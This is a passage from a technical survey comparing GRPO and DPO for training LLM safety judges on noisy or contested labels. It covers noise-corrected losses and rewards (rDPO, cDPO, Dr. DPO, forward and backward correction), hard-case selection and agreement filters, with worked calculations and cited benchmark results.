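GRPO departs from this formula by standardising the rewards and by using a penalty that behaves differently. The usual KL penalty averages over the outputs of the model in training, but Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's version acts essentially like the reverse, which averages over the reference model's outputs. The reverse form heavily penalises a judge for abandoning a verdict that the reference model often gives. The table shows the effect of each change, assuming large groups and a label from a new annotator each time training returns to the item.

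| Objective, with *q* = 0.6 and β = 0.1 | Odds of "unsafe" | Share of "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, for comparison | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Reward without standardisation, GRPO's penalty | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| Reward without standardisation, usual KL penalty | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Reward with standardisation, GRPO's penalty | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| DPO on all the labels | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Reward with standardisation, usual KL penalty | no practical limit | nearly 100% |

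The gap between 58 and 7.4 depends heavily on using the same $\beta$ for both. Near an even split, DPO's optimum moves the log-odds about twice as far as reward maximisation does at the same $\beta$. Doubling DPO's $\beta$ to 0.2 gives odds of 7.6 to 1, almost the same as reward maximisation at 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO matches the annotators' split at every *q*. Reward maximisation matches a 60:40 split at a $\beta$ of about 0.49, but the same setting turns a 90:10 split into about 84:16.

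In practice, developers use different penalty strengths for the two routes. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a general-purpose judge by both routes, with a penalty of 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with GRPO, using a penalty of 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter model and none for the 70-billion one. At 0.01, even the gentler formula, without standardisation, gives odds of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one. The reward route therefore has the more extreme optimum at realistic settings, although training may stop long before reaching it.

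Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal that a judge is too certain about items that divide annotators, because they only count verdicts as right or wrong. When Whitehouse and colleagues removed the penalty from the smaller judge, its score on one such test, RM-Bench, fell by 3.6 points, but its scores on five others changed by less than one point. Huang and colleagues did see a drift to extremes in one experiment, where they asked the judge to score both responses and tied the reward to the difference between the scores. The judge learned to give scores such as 0 and 100, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points.

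With only one recorded label, both routes give more extreme results. Reward maximisation at $\beta = 0.1$ settles at odds of $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1, in favour of that annotator's verdict, and DPO has no finite optimum. In a real judge, other items share the same parameters, which would change all these figures.

### What each route does to the reasoning

An outcome reward gives credit for any argument that ends in the labeled verdict. In the earlier group of eight, both "unsafe" rollouts get the same credit, even if one is based on the claim that the user wanted private information and the other on a misreading of the reply as an offer to help. The six rollouts that correctly end in "safe" get the same penalty, whether their reasoning is careful or sloppy. If all eight begin by summarizing the request, the credit and penalties for that step cancel out. The update therefore mostly strengthens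 what distinguishes the "unsafe" rollouts, which here is their mistaken reasoning.

DPO compares one preferred text with one rejected text, so accidental differences between them also affect training. If the preferred judgement happens to be longer or to use a stock phrase, the update reinforces those features along with the argument. Random differences should average out over many pairs, but differences that come from how the developer produced the texts may not.

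One such method is Think-J's DPO version, in which Huang and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to write reasoning for a verdict it is given. If the judge's verdict matches the label, the critic writes a rejected judgement for the opposite verdict. If it doesn't match, the critic writes a preferred judgement for the labeled verdict. Think-J compares two responses, but a safety judge could be trained in the same way. If that judge correctly called the mislabeled refusal "safe", its sound reasoning would become the rejected text, and the critic's reasoning for "unsafe" would become the preferred text. As with the hints described earlier, every mislabeled item would yield a reversed pair.

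Developers still have a reason to use a critic. On RewardBench, a Llama judge scored 2.0 points higher and a Qwen judge 1.6 points higher when trained on the critic's pairs than when trained on pairs sampled from the judge itself.

The two routes can also train different parts of the reasoning. Both texts in an EvalPlanner pair, as Saha and colleagues define it, start with the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the DPO margin. DPO therefore directly trains only the execution and the verdict, though it may change the plan indirectly through shared parameters. GRPO gives every part of a rollout, including any plan, the same advantage, so a wrong "unsafe" label could directly strengthen a safety judge's plan to check whether the user's request was harmful. Wrong labels can still affect EvalPlanner's plans, because a supervised stage before DPO trains the model to copy whole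 judgements that match the label.

Wrong labels may also make a model rely more on superficial features, such as response length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half swapped, though the two figures appear to use different correlation measures. These were Bradley–Terry reward models, which use the same form of loss as DPO but do not write judgements, so the evidence for DPO judges is indirect.

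### Judges trained by both routes

J1 and EvalPlanner come closest to a direct comparison. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's 22,000 synthetic response pairs to compare GRPO with DPO. About 17,000 pairs came from real chatbot prompts, with the preferred response answering the original prompt and the rejected one answering an altered version. The other 5,000 were mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent. JudgeBench counts a verdict only if the judge gives it with the responses in both orders.

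| Test | EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | J1 8B (GRPO) | EvalPlanner 70B (DPO) | J1 70B (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 83.4 | 85.6 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |

GRPO clearly leads for the smaller judge, but the difference on safety is only 0.2 points for the larger one. The comparison also isn't perfectly even. EvalPlanner has a supervised stage that J1 lacks. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to report by its RewardBench score, whereas Saha and colleagues chose their version of EvalPlanner using separate validation data. The prompts differed too, but this probably matters little, because J1 scored about the same on RewardBench with a prompt modelled on EvalPlanner's.

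Huang and colleagues compared the two routes within one project, using human preferences from HelpSteer2. With Llama-3-8B, GRPO scored 84.1% on RewardBench and DPO with the critic scored 83.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 85.3% and 83.3%. On the safety part, GRPO led by 2.9 points with Llama and 2.4 with Qwen. The Llama figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical scores in every category for GRPO and another algorithm, Reinforce++, which could be a copying error. GRPO also made ten passes over the training data, while DPO made two.

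The result depended on the judge's initial training. Huang and colleagues first trained both versions on 707 judgements written by DeepSeek-R1, cutting its long reasoning down to a closing explanation. When they kept the long reasoning instead, DPO scored 81.4% and GRPO 78.7%.

Huang and colleagues also trained the Llama judge on HH-RLHF, which is probably noisier than HelpSteer2. DPO reached 78.9% after three rounds. The paper's main result for HH-RLHF is the better of the two routes, 81.1%, so it presumably comes from GRPO. If so, GRPO led by more overall than on HelpSteer2 (2.2 points against 0.9) but by less on safety (1.7 against 2.9). The datasets differ in many other ways, so neither change can be attributed to label noise.

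In a separate *Think-J* test, Huang and colleagues varied data quality by splitting HH-RLHF into four groups according to how far apart a reward model scored the two responses in each pair. On the lower-quality groups, an ordinary classifier fell below chance while Think-J stayed fairly stable. This suggests written reasoning helps with poor data, but the test did not compare GRPO with DPO.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained conventional and reasoning reward models on the same human preferences, using reinforcement learning for the reasoning models. On the full dataset, the reasoning model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.7% against 78.5%) but slightly lower on its safety section (90.6% against 91.4%). The two were trained from different initial models, because reinforcement learning had failed on the one used for the conventional model. Neither was a DPO judge,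 and the researchers had removed items on which annotators strongly disagreed. They also warn against relying on RewardBench, where the best scores exceed 95% and the format of some mathematics answers reveals which one is preferred.

We found no experiment that injects the same label errors into both training routes. Zhu and Kang tested deliberately wrong labels only with outcome rewards. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) flipped preference labels and found DPO among the most sensitive of the preference methods tested, but it did not include reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

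### A controlled comparison

Such an experiment would need several thousand safety items with expert-adjudicated labels, plus contested items each labeled by at least twenty annotators. The researchers would make three versions of the training labels: one clean, one with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and one with the same number of errors concentrated on refusals of harmful requests. For the contested items, they would compare training on a single recorded label per item with training on all the annotators' labels.

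Each version would train four judges from the same starting model:

- a GRPO judge;
- a DPO judge with pairs sampled once before training;
- a DPO judge with pairs sampled again at regular intervals;
- a DPO judge with a critic that writes a pair for every item.

Resampling the pairs would separate the effect of DPO's loss from the effect of old data. If the analysis of the mislabeled refusal is right, the resampled DPO judge should handle scattered errors about as well as the GRPO judge, and the judge trained with a critic should do worst. If resampling made no difference, the loss would be the more likely cause of any gap. Errors concentrated on refusals should harm all four judges, especially if the starting model already tends to grade the request.

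The researchers would have to give all four judges the same amount of compute and choose penalty strengths that let each one drift equally far from the starting model on clean data. They should report accuracy against the adjudicated labels separately for mislabeled training items, new refusals and everything else. Detecting a 3-point difference between two judges that are about 85% accurate takes roughly 2,200 test items of each kind, or fewer if both judges answer the same items. On contested items, they would compare the share of "unsafe" verdicts over about 100 samples with *q*. Reviewers who didn't know how each judge was trained would also check whether its reasoning applied the policy to the response or to the user's request.

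## Losses and rewards corrected for a known noise rate

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can change the loss or the reward so that the errors cancel on average, even without knowing which labels are wrong.

### The unbiased loss

Natarajan and colleagues worked out the method for classification with two classes in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt it to rewards. Suppose the noise is uniform with rate $\varepsilon$. Write $\ell(y)$ for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $\ell(\bar y)$ for the loss on the other label. The corrected loss is

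$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose polite refusals are safe, a judge gives them a 90% probability of being safe, and 20% of the labels are wrong. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gives the label.

| Recorded label on a refusal | Share of refusals | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
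| "safe" (correct) | 80% | 0.105 | −0.627 |
| "unsafe" (wrong) | 20% | 2.303 | 3.035 |
| Average | | 0.545 | 0.105 |

The corrected average is exactly the loss the judge would have if every label were correct, but individual labels stay wrong. On a mislabeled refusal, the corrected loss is higher than the ordinary one, so training pushes the judge harder towards the wrong verdict. Correctly labeled refusals offset this in the average, but a judge that memorises individual items would do worse with the correction than without it.

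With uniform noise, correction mainly changes the judge's confidence. If 20% of labels are flipped, the ordinary loss is lowest when the judge gives a safe item an 80% probability of being safe, so its verdict is still right. Correction matters more when one type of mistake is much more common than the other. The method can use separate noise rates for unsafe and safe items, as long as they add up to less than 100%. If annotators miss 60% of the unsafe items and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, most unsafe items are labeled "safe", and an ordinary judge would learn to let them through. An operator could also fix this after training by flagging every item that the judge rates as at least 25% likely to be unsafe.

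The correction increases variance. It divides the gap between the two possible losses by $1-2\varepsilon$, which in the example widens the gap on a refusal from 2.20 to 3.66. At a noise rate of 40% the gap is five times its uncorrected size, and at 45% it is ten times.

### cDPO and rDPO

Two versions of DPO use a known flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, attribute the older one, conservative DPO or cDPO, to a 2023 note by Mitchell. It treats each recorded preference as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

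$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is label smoothing, and it gives a lone pair a finite best margin, which is 2.20 for an assumed flip rate of 10%. Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO or rDPO, applies Natarajan's correction instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

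Plain DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from that weight, while rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the case where the model already favours the better text by a margin of 2 and 10% of the pairs are reversed.

| Loss | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a reversed pair | Average push towards the better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
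| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| DPO with no reversed pairs | 0.12 | | 0.12 |

rDPO restores the push that clean data would give, although it also strengthens the pull of each reversed pair. cDPO makes the model less sure than plain DPO does, because it softens labels that the noise has already softened. If the model treats all the pairs alike, the cDPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. With 40% of pairs reversed, plain DPO settles at a 60% preference for the better text and cDPO at 52%.

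rDPO has the opposite problem on a pair that the model memorises. Plain DPO's weight falls towards zero as the margin grows, but rDPO's never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With an assumed noise rate of 10%, the weight starts at 0.625 and levels off at 0.125, so the margin keeps growing at a fifth of its original speed, in whichever direction the label points.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's estimation error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO on clean labels. Im and Li's theory has the same factor. The paper also says the variance stays bounded, but this applies to the loss before it is divided by $1-2\varepsilon$.

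A third loss, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$, is the negative log-likelihood of the noisy label rather than the true one. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because, like cDPO, it does not equal the clean loss on average. This objection seems too strict, because the loss is still minimized at the margin that clean labels would give. It also gives reversed pairs less weight. With 10% noise, a reversed pair has a weight of 0.43 when the model favours the better text by a margin of 2, and 0.12 when the margin is 4.

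### Tests of cDPO and rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations in place of human annotators, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the preferences at random. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO on clean data also scored 0.99.

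Smoothing did help in the setup that trains a separate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. So cDPO's poor result may come from using smoothing inside DPO rather than from smoothing in general.

The review test fits rDPO's assumptions almost perfectly, because every pair has a clear winner and the same chance of having its label flipped. On HH-RLHF, rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 10% improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

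### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating a noise rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, gives more weight to pairs that the model already orders as the label does. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\, \text{mean}\!\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right],$$

where the mean runs over the pairs and $\beta'$ controls how strongly the method discounts pairs that fit badly. As $\beta'$ grows very large, the loss approaches plain DPO.

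Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with two pairs, one with a log-likelihood, $\log\sigma(m)$, of −0.1 and a flipped one at −1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the first pair gets a weight of 2.0 and the flipped pair almost none. With their recommended setting of $\beta' = 1$, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. These weights multiply the ones DPO already applies, and at $\beta' = 1$ the product is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for margins of 2 and −2. If 10% of similar pairs are reversed, the reversed pairs therefore contribute 10% of the summed gradient magnitude at every margin, whereas under plain DPO their share rises to one half.

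Dr. DPO's formula picks the reweighting that makes the data fit the model best, although Wu and colleagues present it as optimising for the worst case. The method therefore depends on the model being mostly right. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so all pairs have equal weight. Later, the method gives less weight to a correct label on an item the model misjudges, just as it would to a label error.

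Wu and colleagues compared the methods on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, flipping labels at random. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each trained model ranked the same way the annotators did.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

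Dr. DPO leads in every row, but most of its lead was already present with no labels flipped. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, plain DPO lost 8.4 points, Dr. DPO 7.4 and rDPO 7.3. Wu and colleagues think the lead at 0% reflects errors already in the dataset, which is plausible but hard to check because the test labels come from the same dataset. Errors in the test labels probably also make the measured losses too small. If a quarter of those labels were wrong at random, plain DPO's true accuracy would have fallen from 77% to 60%.

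In the same paper, GPT-4 also compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0% when 40% of labels were flipped, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. More noise should not improve a model, so this measure probably isn't reliable enough to rank the methods.

### Corrected rewards

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections for outcome rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both use the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct rollouts that earn the reward, the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of incorrect rollouts that earn it, and their difference, *J* = TPR − FPR.

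Backward correction applies Natarajan's idea to the reward itself:

$$\hat R = \frac{R - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, the correction changes a recorded reward of 1 to 1.29 and a recorded reward of 0 to −0.14. On average, correct rollouts then receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones receive 0.

When the noise rates are constant, the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, and GRPO's standardisation cancels both changes, as it does with graded rewards for contested items. Both papers note this problem and solve it in different ways.

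Cai and colleagues replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing divisor and, by default, subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group. That subtraction still removes the shift, so the correction only multiplies the reward's contribution to the update by $1/J$, or 1.43 in the example, without changing its direction. A developer could get the same update from the uncorrected rewards by raising the learning rate by 43% and lowering the drift penalty by 30%.

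Forward correction multiplies each rollout's update by

$$w = R - \text{TPR},$$

which is +0.2 for a rewarded rollout and −0.8 for an unrewarded one when TPR is 0.8. For correct rollouts these weights average zero, and for incorrect ones they average $-J$, so the update works by making incorrect answers less likely. The method needs only one of the two rates. Cai and colleagues do not subtract the group's mean here, because that would turn the update back into the uncorrected one.

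In theory, subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect on the average update, so forward correction and the uncorrected reward also give average updates in the same direction. Cai and colleagues say that the constant still matters in practice, where groups are small and training clips the updates. One difference is that the model now learns from unanimous groups. If all eight rollouts correctly call a mislabeled refusal "safe", GRPO with the uncorrected reward produces no update from the group, while forward correction penalises all eight.

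### Estimating the noise in the experiments

In their main experiment, Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker that sometimes rejects correct answers. They sent a random 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model, TinyV, and used its decisions to estimate the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

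| Model | Untrained | Checker alone | Checker and TinyV | With forward correction as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Given eight attempts at each problem, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction than with the checker alone.

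The gains were much larger in a test with artificial noise that depended on the answer's format. The reward rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, and accepted 20% of incorrect answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dropped from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction.

These tests compare standardised GRPO on noisy rewards with corrected methods that omit standardisation. They do not include uncorrected rewards without standardisation, so the benefit might come from dropping that step or from the different step size. The paper's test of wrong noise rates fits this explanation. Backward correction did worse when given rates that were too high, which makes the steps larger, while forward correction was hardly affected by errors in the rate. Cai and colleagues attribute the worse results for backward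 correction to higher variance in the corrected rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues still standardise the rewards, but with a different divisor. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part expected from the noise, and divide by the square root of what is left. This square root estimates the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. Within a group, every advantage still changes by the same factor, but the factor now differs between items and is largest where the model's answers nearly all agree.

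That variance estimate is unstable in small groups. With 20% noise and one rewarded rollout out of eight, it is −0.10. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative values with a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.01, the single rewarded rollout would get an advantage of about 14.6, compared with 2.65 in ordinary GRPO. A judge that is usually right produces a group like this when it makes one mistake on a mislabeled item, so the correction could greatly amplify the error.

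The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-0.6B and two off-the-shelf reward models. To estimate the noise rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers to create known mistakes.

| Reward model | GRPO, no correction | Corrected reward, ordinary standardisation | Corrected reward, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
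| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues argue that standardisation cancels the correction, so the first two columns should match. The columns differ by 3.7 points for the first reward model, which suggests that chance differences between runs can be that large. The gains from the new divisor are smaller, at 2.7 and 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues instead interpret the drop to 72.8% as evidence that the corrected reward needs the new divisor.

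El Mansouri and colleagues also applied the correction to Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction is again just a factor of $1/J$. With an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8, it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, above the 65.7% the model reached with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the drift penalty in the original runs was too strong for this model, and that a larger factor on the reward would have helped with perfect rewards too.

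### When the noise rate varies between items

Both reward corrections assume that, given whether an answer is correct, the reward's mistakes don't depend on what the model wrote. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains when this assumption fails. Even in their format test, rewording an answer could change its reward, whereas a wrong label in a judge's dataset does not change. The wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments did not change either, and forward correction did not consistently help there, even with the true noise rate.

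A single average rate can also make matters worse. In the earlier example, annotators mislabel 60% of refusals of harmful requests but only 3.75% of everything else, for an average of 15%. If a share *r* of similar items carry the label "unsafe", the corrected loss has the same effect as ordinary training with a share

$$r' = \frac{r-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Correcting with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ raises the share of "unsafe" labels on the refusals from 60% to 64%, which is further from the truth. For the other safe items, the share falls from 3.75% to −16%. With a negative share, the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the judge towards "safe" even after the judge is practically certain.

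Separate rates for each kind of item would avoid this, but someone has to measure them. Estimating a 15% error rate to within 2.5 points takes about 780 expert-checked labels, and each additional kind of item needs its own sample. A developer who found that most refusals were mislabeled could simply relabel them.

*RE-PO* describes a way to replace the single noise rate with a separate probability that each label is correct. It estimates these probabilities by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. When each item has only one label, the estimate has to be based on how well that label fits the model or the labels of similar items. If most refusals are mislabeled, the few correct labels would look like the errors. Dr. DPO's weights would have the same problem.

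### Contested items

All these corrections are meant to recover a true label that noise has hidden. A contested item has no true label, and the corrections treat labels that differ from the majority's as noise.

Suppose 60% of annotators call an item unsafe and the developer records all their votes. The corrected loss replaces the real split with the one given by the formula for $r'$. The last column shows where a judge that starts undecided and writes only a verdict would end up after rDPO training with the usual $\beta = 0.1$.

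| Assumed noise rate | Split after correction | Final odds of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 60% | 58 to 1 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 165 to 1 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 30% | 75% | 59,049 to 1 |
| 40% | 100% | no limit |

Disagreement over contested items can also inflate the assumed noise rate. In the earlier example of 20% disagreement, a developer who blamed carelessness would estimate an error rate of about 11%, even if contested items caused all the disagreement. The correction would then push the judge beyond certainty on the clear items as well.

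Dr. DPO needs no noise rate but has a similar effect. At $\beta' = 1$, an item with a share *q* of "unsafe" votes contributes $q\,\sigma(m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-m)$ to the average that training maximises, where $m$ is the margin for "unsafe". This has the same form as the expected outcome reward, and it is highest when the model gives the majority label all the probability. At $\beta' = 2$, the best margin is finite but still twice as large as plain DPO's.

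For outcome rewards, the factor of $1/J$ weakens the drift penalty. In the earlier calculation without standardisation, a 60:40 item and a penalty of 0.1 gave odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of "unsafe". Correcting for an assumed noise rate of 20% raises the odds to 28 to 1.

cDPO errs in the other direction. With an assumed rate of 20% it turns a 60:40 split into 56:44, but it softens a unanimous vote as well, to 80:20. A single noise rate can't do better, because keeping the clear items certain and the contested ones uncertain takes a separate target for each item.

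## Choosing, dropping and correcting training examples

A developer can also change the training data instead of the loss. Two common ways of choosing training items conflict. Hard-case selection concentrates on items where the judge's own rollouts disagree, because the judge has the most to learn from them. An agreement filter discards items where annotators or other judges disagree, because their labels are the least reliable. Many borderline items meet both criteria, so one project gives them extra weight and another deletes them.

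### Hard-case selection

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned a judge on WildGuardMix with reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then sampled four verdicts from the judge for each training item. All four matched the label on 85% of the items. They called an item hard if two or three verdicts matched, and added extra copies of these items to the training set. A second round of supervised fine-tuning raised average F1 by about half a point. Judges trained on different random samples of 5,000 items also varied by about half a point, so the gain may be partly luck.

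Training on the hard items with GRPO lowered the best judge's average F1 by 1.1%, even though the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and group sizes from 4 to 16. That judge improved by 1% on one set of jailbreak responses but lost 1% to 2% on every other task. They conclude that GRPO has trouble improving a judge that has already learned from a strong teacher. Wrong labels among the hard items could also have contributed to the drop, but they did not test this.

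Sreedhar and colleagues present their rule as a way to separate hard items from annotation noise, and requiring at least two matches does help. A more common rule keeps every item on which the samples disagree. The table shows how often each rule selects an item when the judge gives four independent verdicts.

| Judge's chance of giving the labeled verdict | Selected if the verdicts disagree | Selected if two or three match |
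|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 34% |
| 70% | 75% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% | 63% |
| 30% | 75% | 34% |
| 10% | 34% | 5% |

If a judge is right 90% of the time on some kind of item, it gives the labeled verdict 90% of the time when the label is right and 10% when the label is wrong. The common rule selects both kinds of label equally often, while the stricter rule selects the wrong ones about a seventh as often. But the judge also rarely gives the labeled verdict when the label is correct and the item is one it usually gets wrong. The stricter rule discards that item too, although training on it would help the judge most. The judge may well be evenly split on contested items, and items with an even split often pass either rule.

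In the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard items, 7% of the labels were wrong. With four samples per item, the share of wrong labels rises to 19% under the common rule and 13% under the stricter one.

Both rules also miss any mistake the judge has already learned. Sreedhar and colleagues sampled from a judge trained on WildGuardMix labels. If that judge had learned to call polite refusals "unsafe", its four verdicts on the mislabeled refusal about the Pilates trainer would all match, and the item would count among the 85%.

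In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the common rule to a judge that also handles images, video and audio. After supervised fine-tuning on 181,000 examples, they sample several outputs per item, drop the items whose outputs are all right or all wrong, and run GRPO on the rest. GRPO would learn little from the dropped items at that point, so dropping them mainly saves computing time. It also gives some protection against wrong labels, because it permanently keeps a mislabeled item out of reinforcement learning if the fine-tuned judge gives the same verdict in every sample. But the supervised stage has already trained the judge on that wrong label.

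GRPO raised F1 by 0.9 to 1.3 points over supervised fine-tuning, depending on the size of the judge and the task. Zhu and colleagues compare versions with and without a penalty for long reasoning, but they don't compare training on selected and unselected data, so the gain can't be attributed to the selection. They also acknowledge that a different safety policy could change the labels of items near the boundary, which are the ones they select.

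### Hard regions and a shifted boundary

Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, looks for hard regions instead of hard items. The method divides prompts into a grid of harm topics and ways of asking. At several points during training, it samples eight verdicts on each of a set of unseen prompts and records the share that match the labels. Write $r_c^k$ for that share in cell *c* at checkpoint *k*, and $\bar r^k$ for the average over all cells. The score of a cell is

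$$s_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_c^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}.$$

A cell that improves along with the others scores close to 1, and one that lags far behind gets a large negative score. Mastered cells get no new training data, while cells that are still improving get more.

Accuracy in one cell, on the difference between public and private information, stayed at 80% while the average rose to 98%. That cell scored −11.9, and the next-worst scored −0.33. Zhang had earlier added 187 untargeted examples on privacy without raising accuracy. Examples aimed at the judge's mistakes, such as those on questions about fictional characters, raised accuracy on privacy from 73.3% to 80%. Those percentages match 11 and 12 right answers out of 15, so the gain may come from very few items.

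A low score isn't enough to tell why a cell is stuck. If 20% of the labels in a cell were wrong, a judge that gave the right verdict every time would also stay at 80%, and training it on more examples with the same kind of mistake would make the judge worse.

Zhang then trained an existing guard model with GRPO, dropping groups in which all the verdicts agreed. The table shows the model's error rates before and after this training. XSTest contains many harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*.

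| Test | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary prompts | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| ToxicChat | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

The training appeared to work well on XSTest, but the judge's average error rate over safe and unsafe prompts rose on the adversarial prompts and on ToxicChat. Zhang concludes that the training traded false alarms against misses without making the judge better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

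Sreedhar and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning tended to make their judges miss more harmful items. Annotator mistakes can't explain the shift in Zhang's judge, because a generator wrote each prompt to fit a label chosen in advance. The selection of training prompts is a likelier cause. The starting model's errors were mostly false alarms, so the prompts on which its rollouts disagreed were probably mostly harmless, and training on them taught it to answer "safe" more often.

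### Agreement filters and kappa

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes disputed items. They trained encoders, small classifiers that score text but don't generate it, on 563,216 prompt–response pairs. Seven existing judges voted on each response, and the majority set the label.

To measure how far the judges agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labelers. If *h* of *n* judges call item *i* harmful, the share of pairs of judges that agree on it is

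$$P_i = \frac{h(h-1) + (n-h)(n-h-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With seven judges, agreement on an item is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.52 for a five-to-two split and 0.43 for a four-to-three split. Let $\bar P$ be the average agreement over all items and *t* the share of all votes that are "harmful". Two votes drawn at random would agree with probability $P_e = t^2 + (1-t)^2$. The formula is then the same as for Cohen's kappa, with $\bar P$ as the observed agreement and $P_e$ as the agreement expected by chance.

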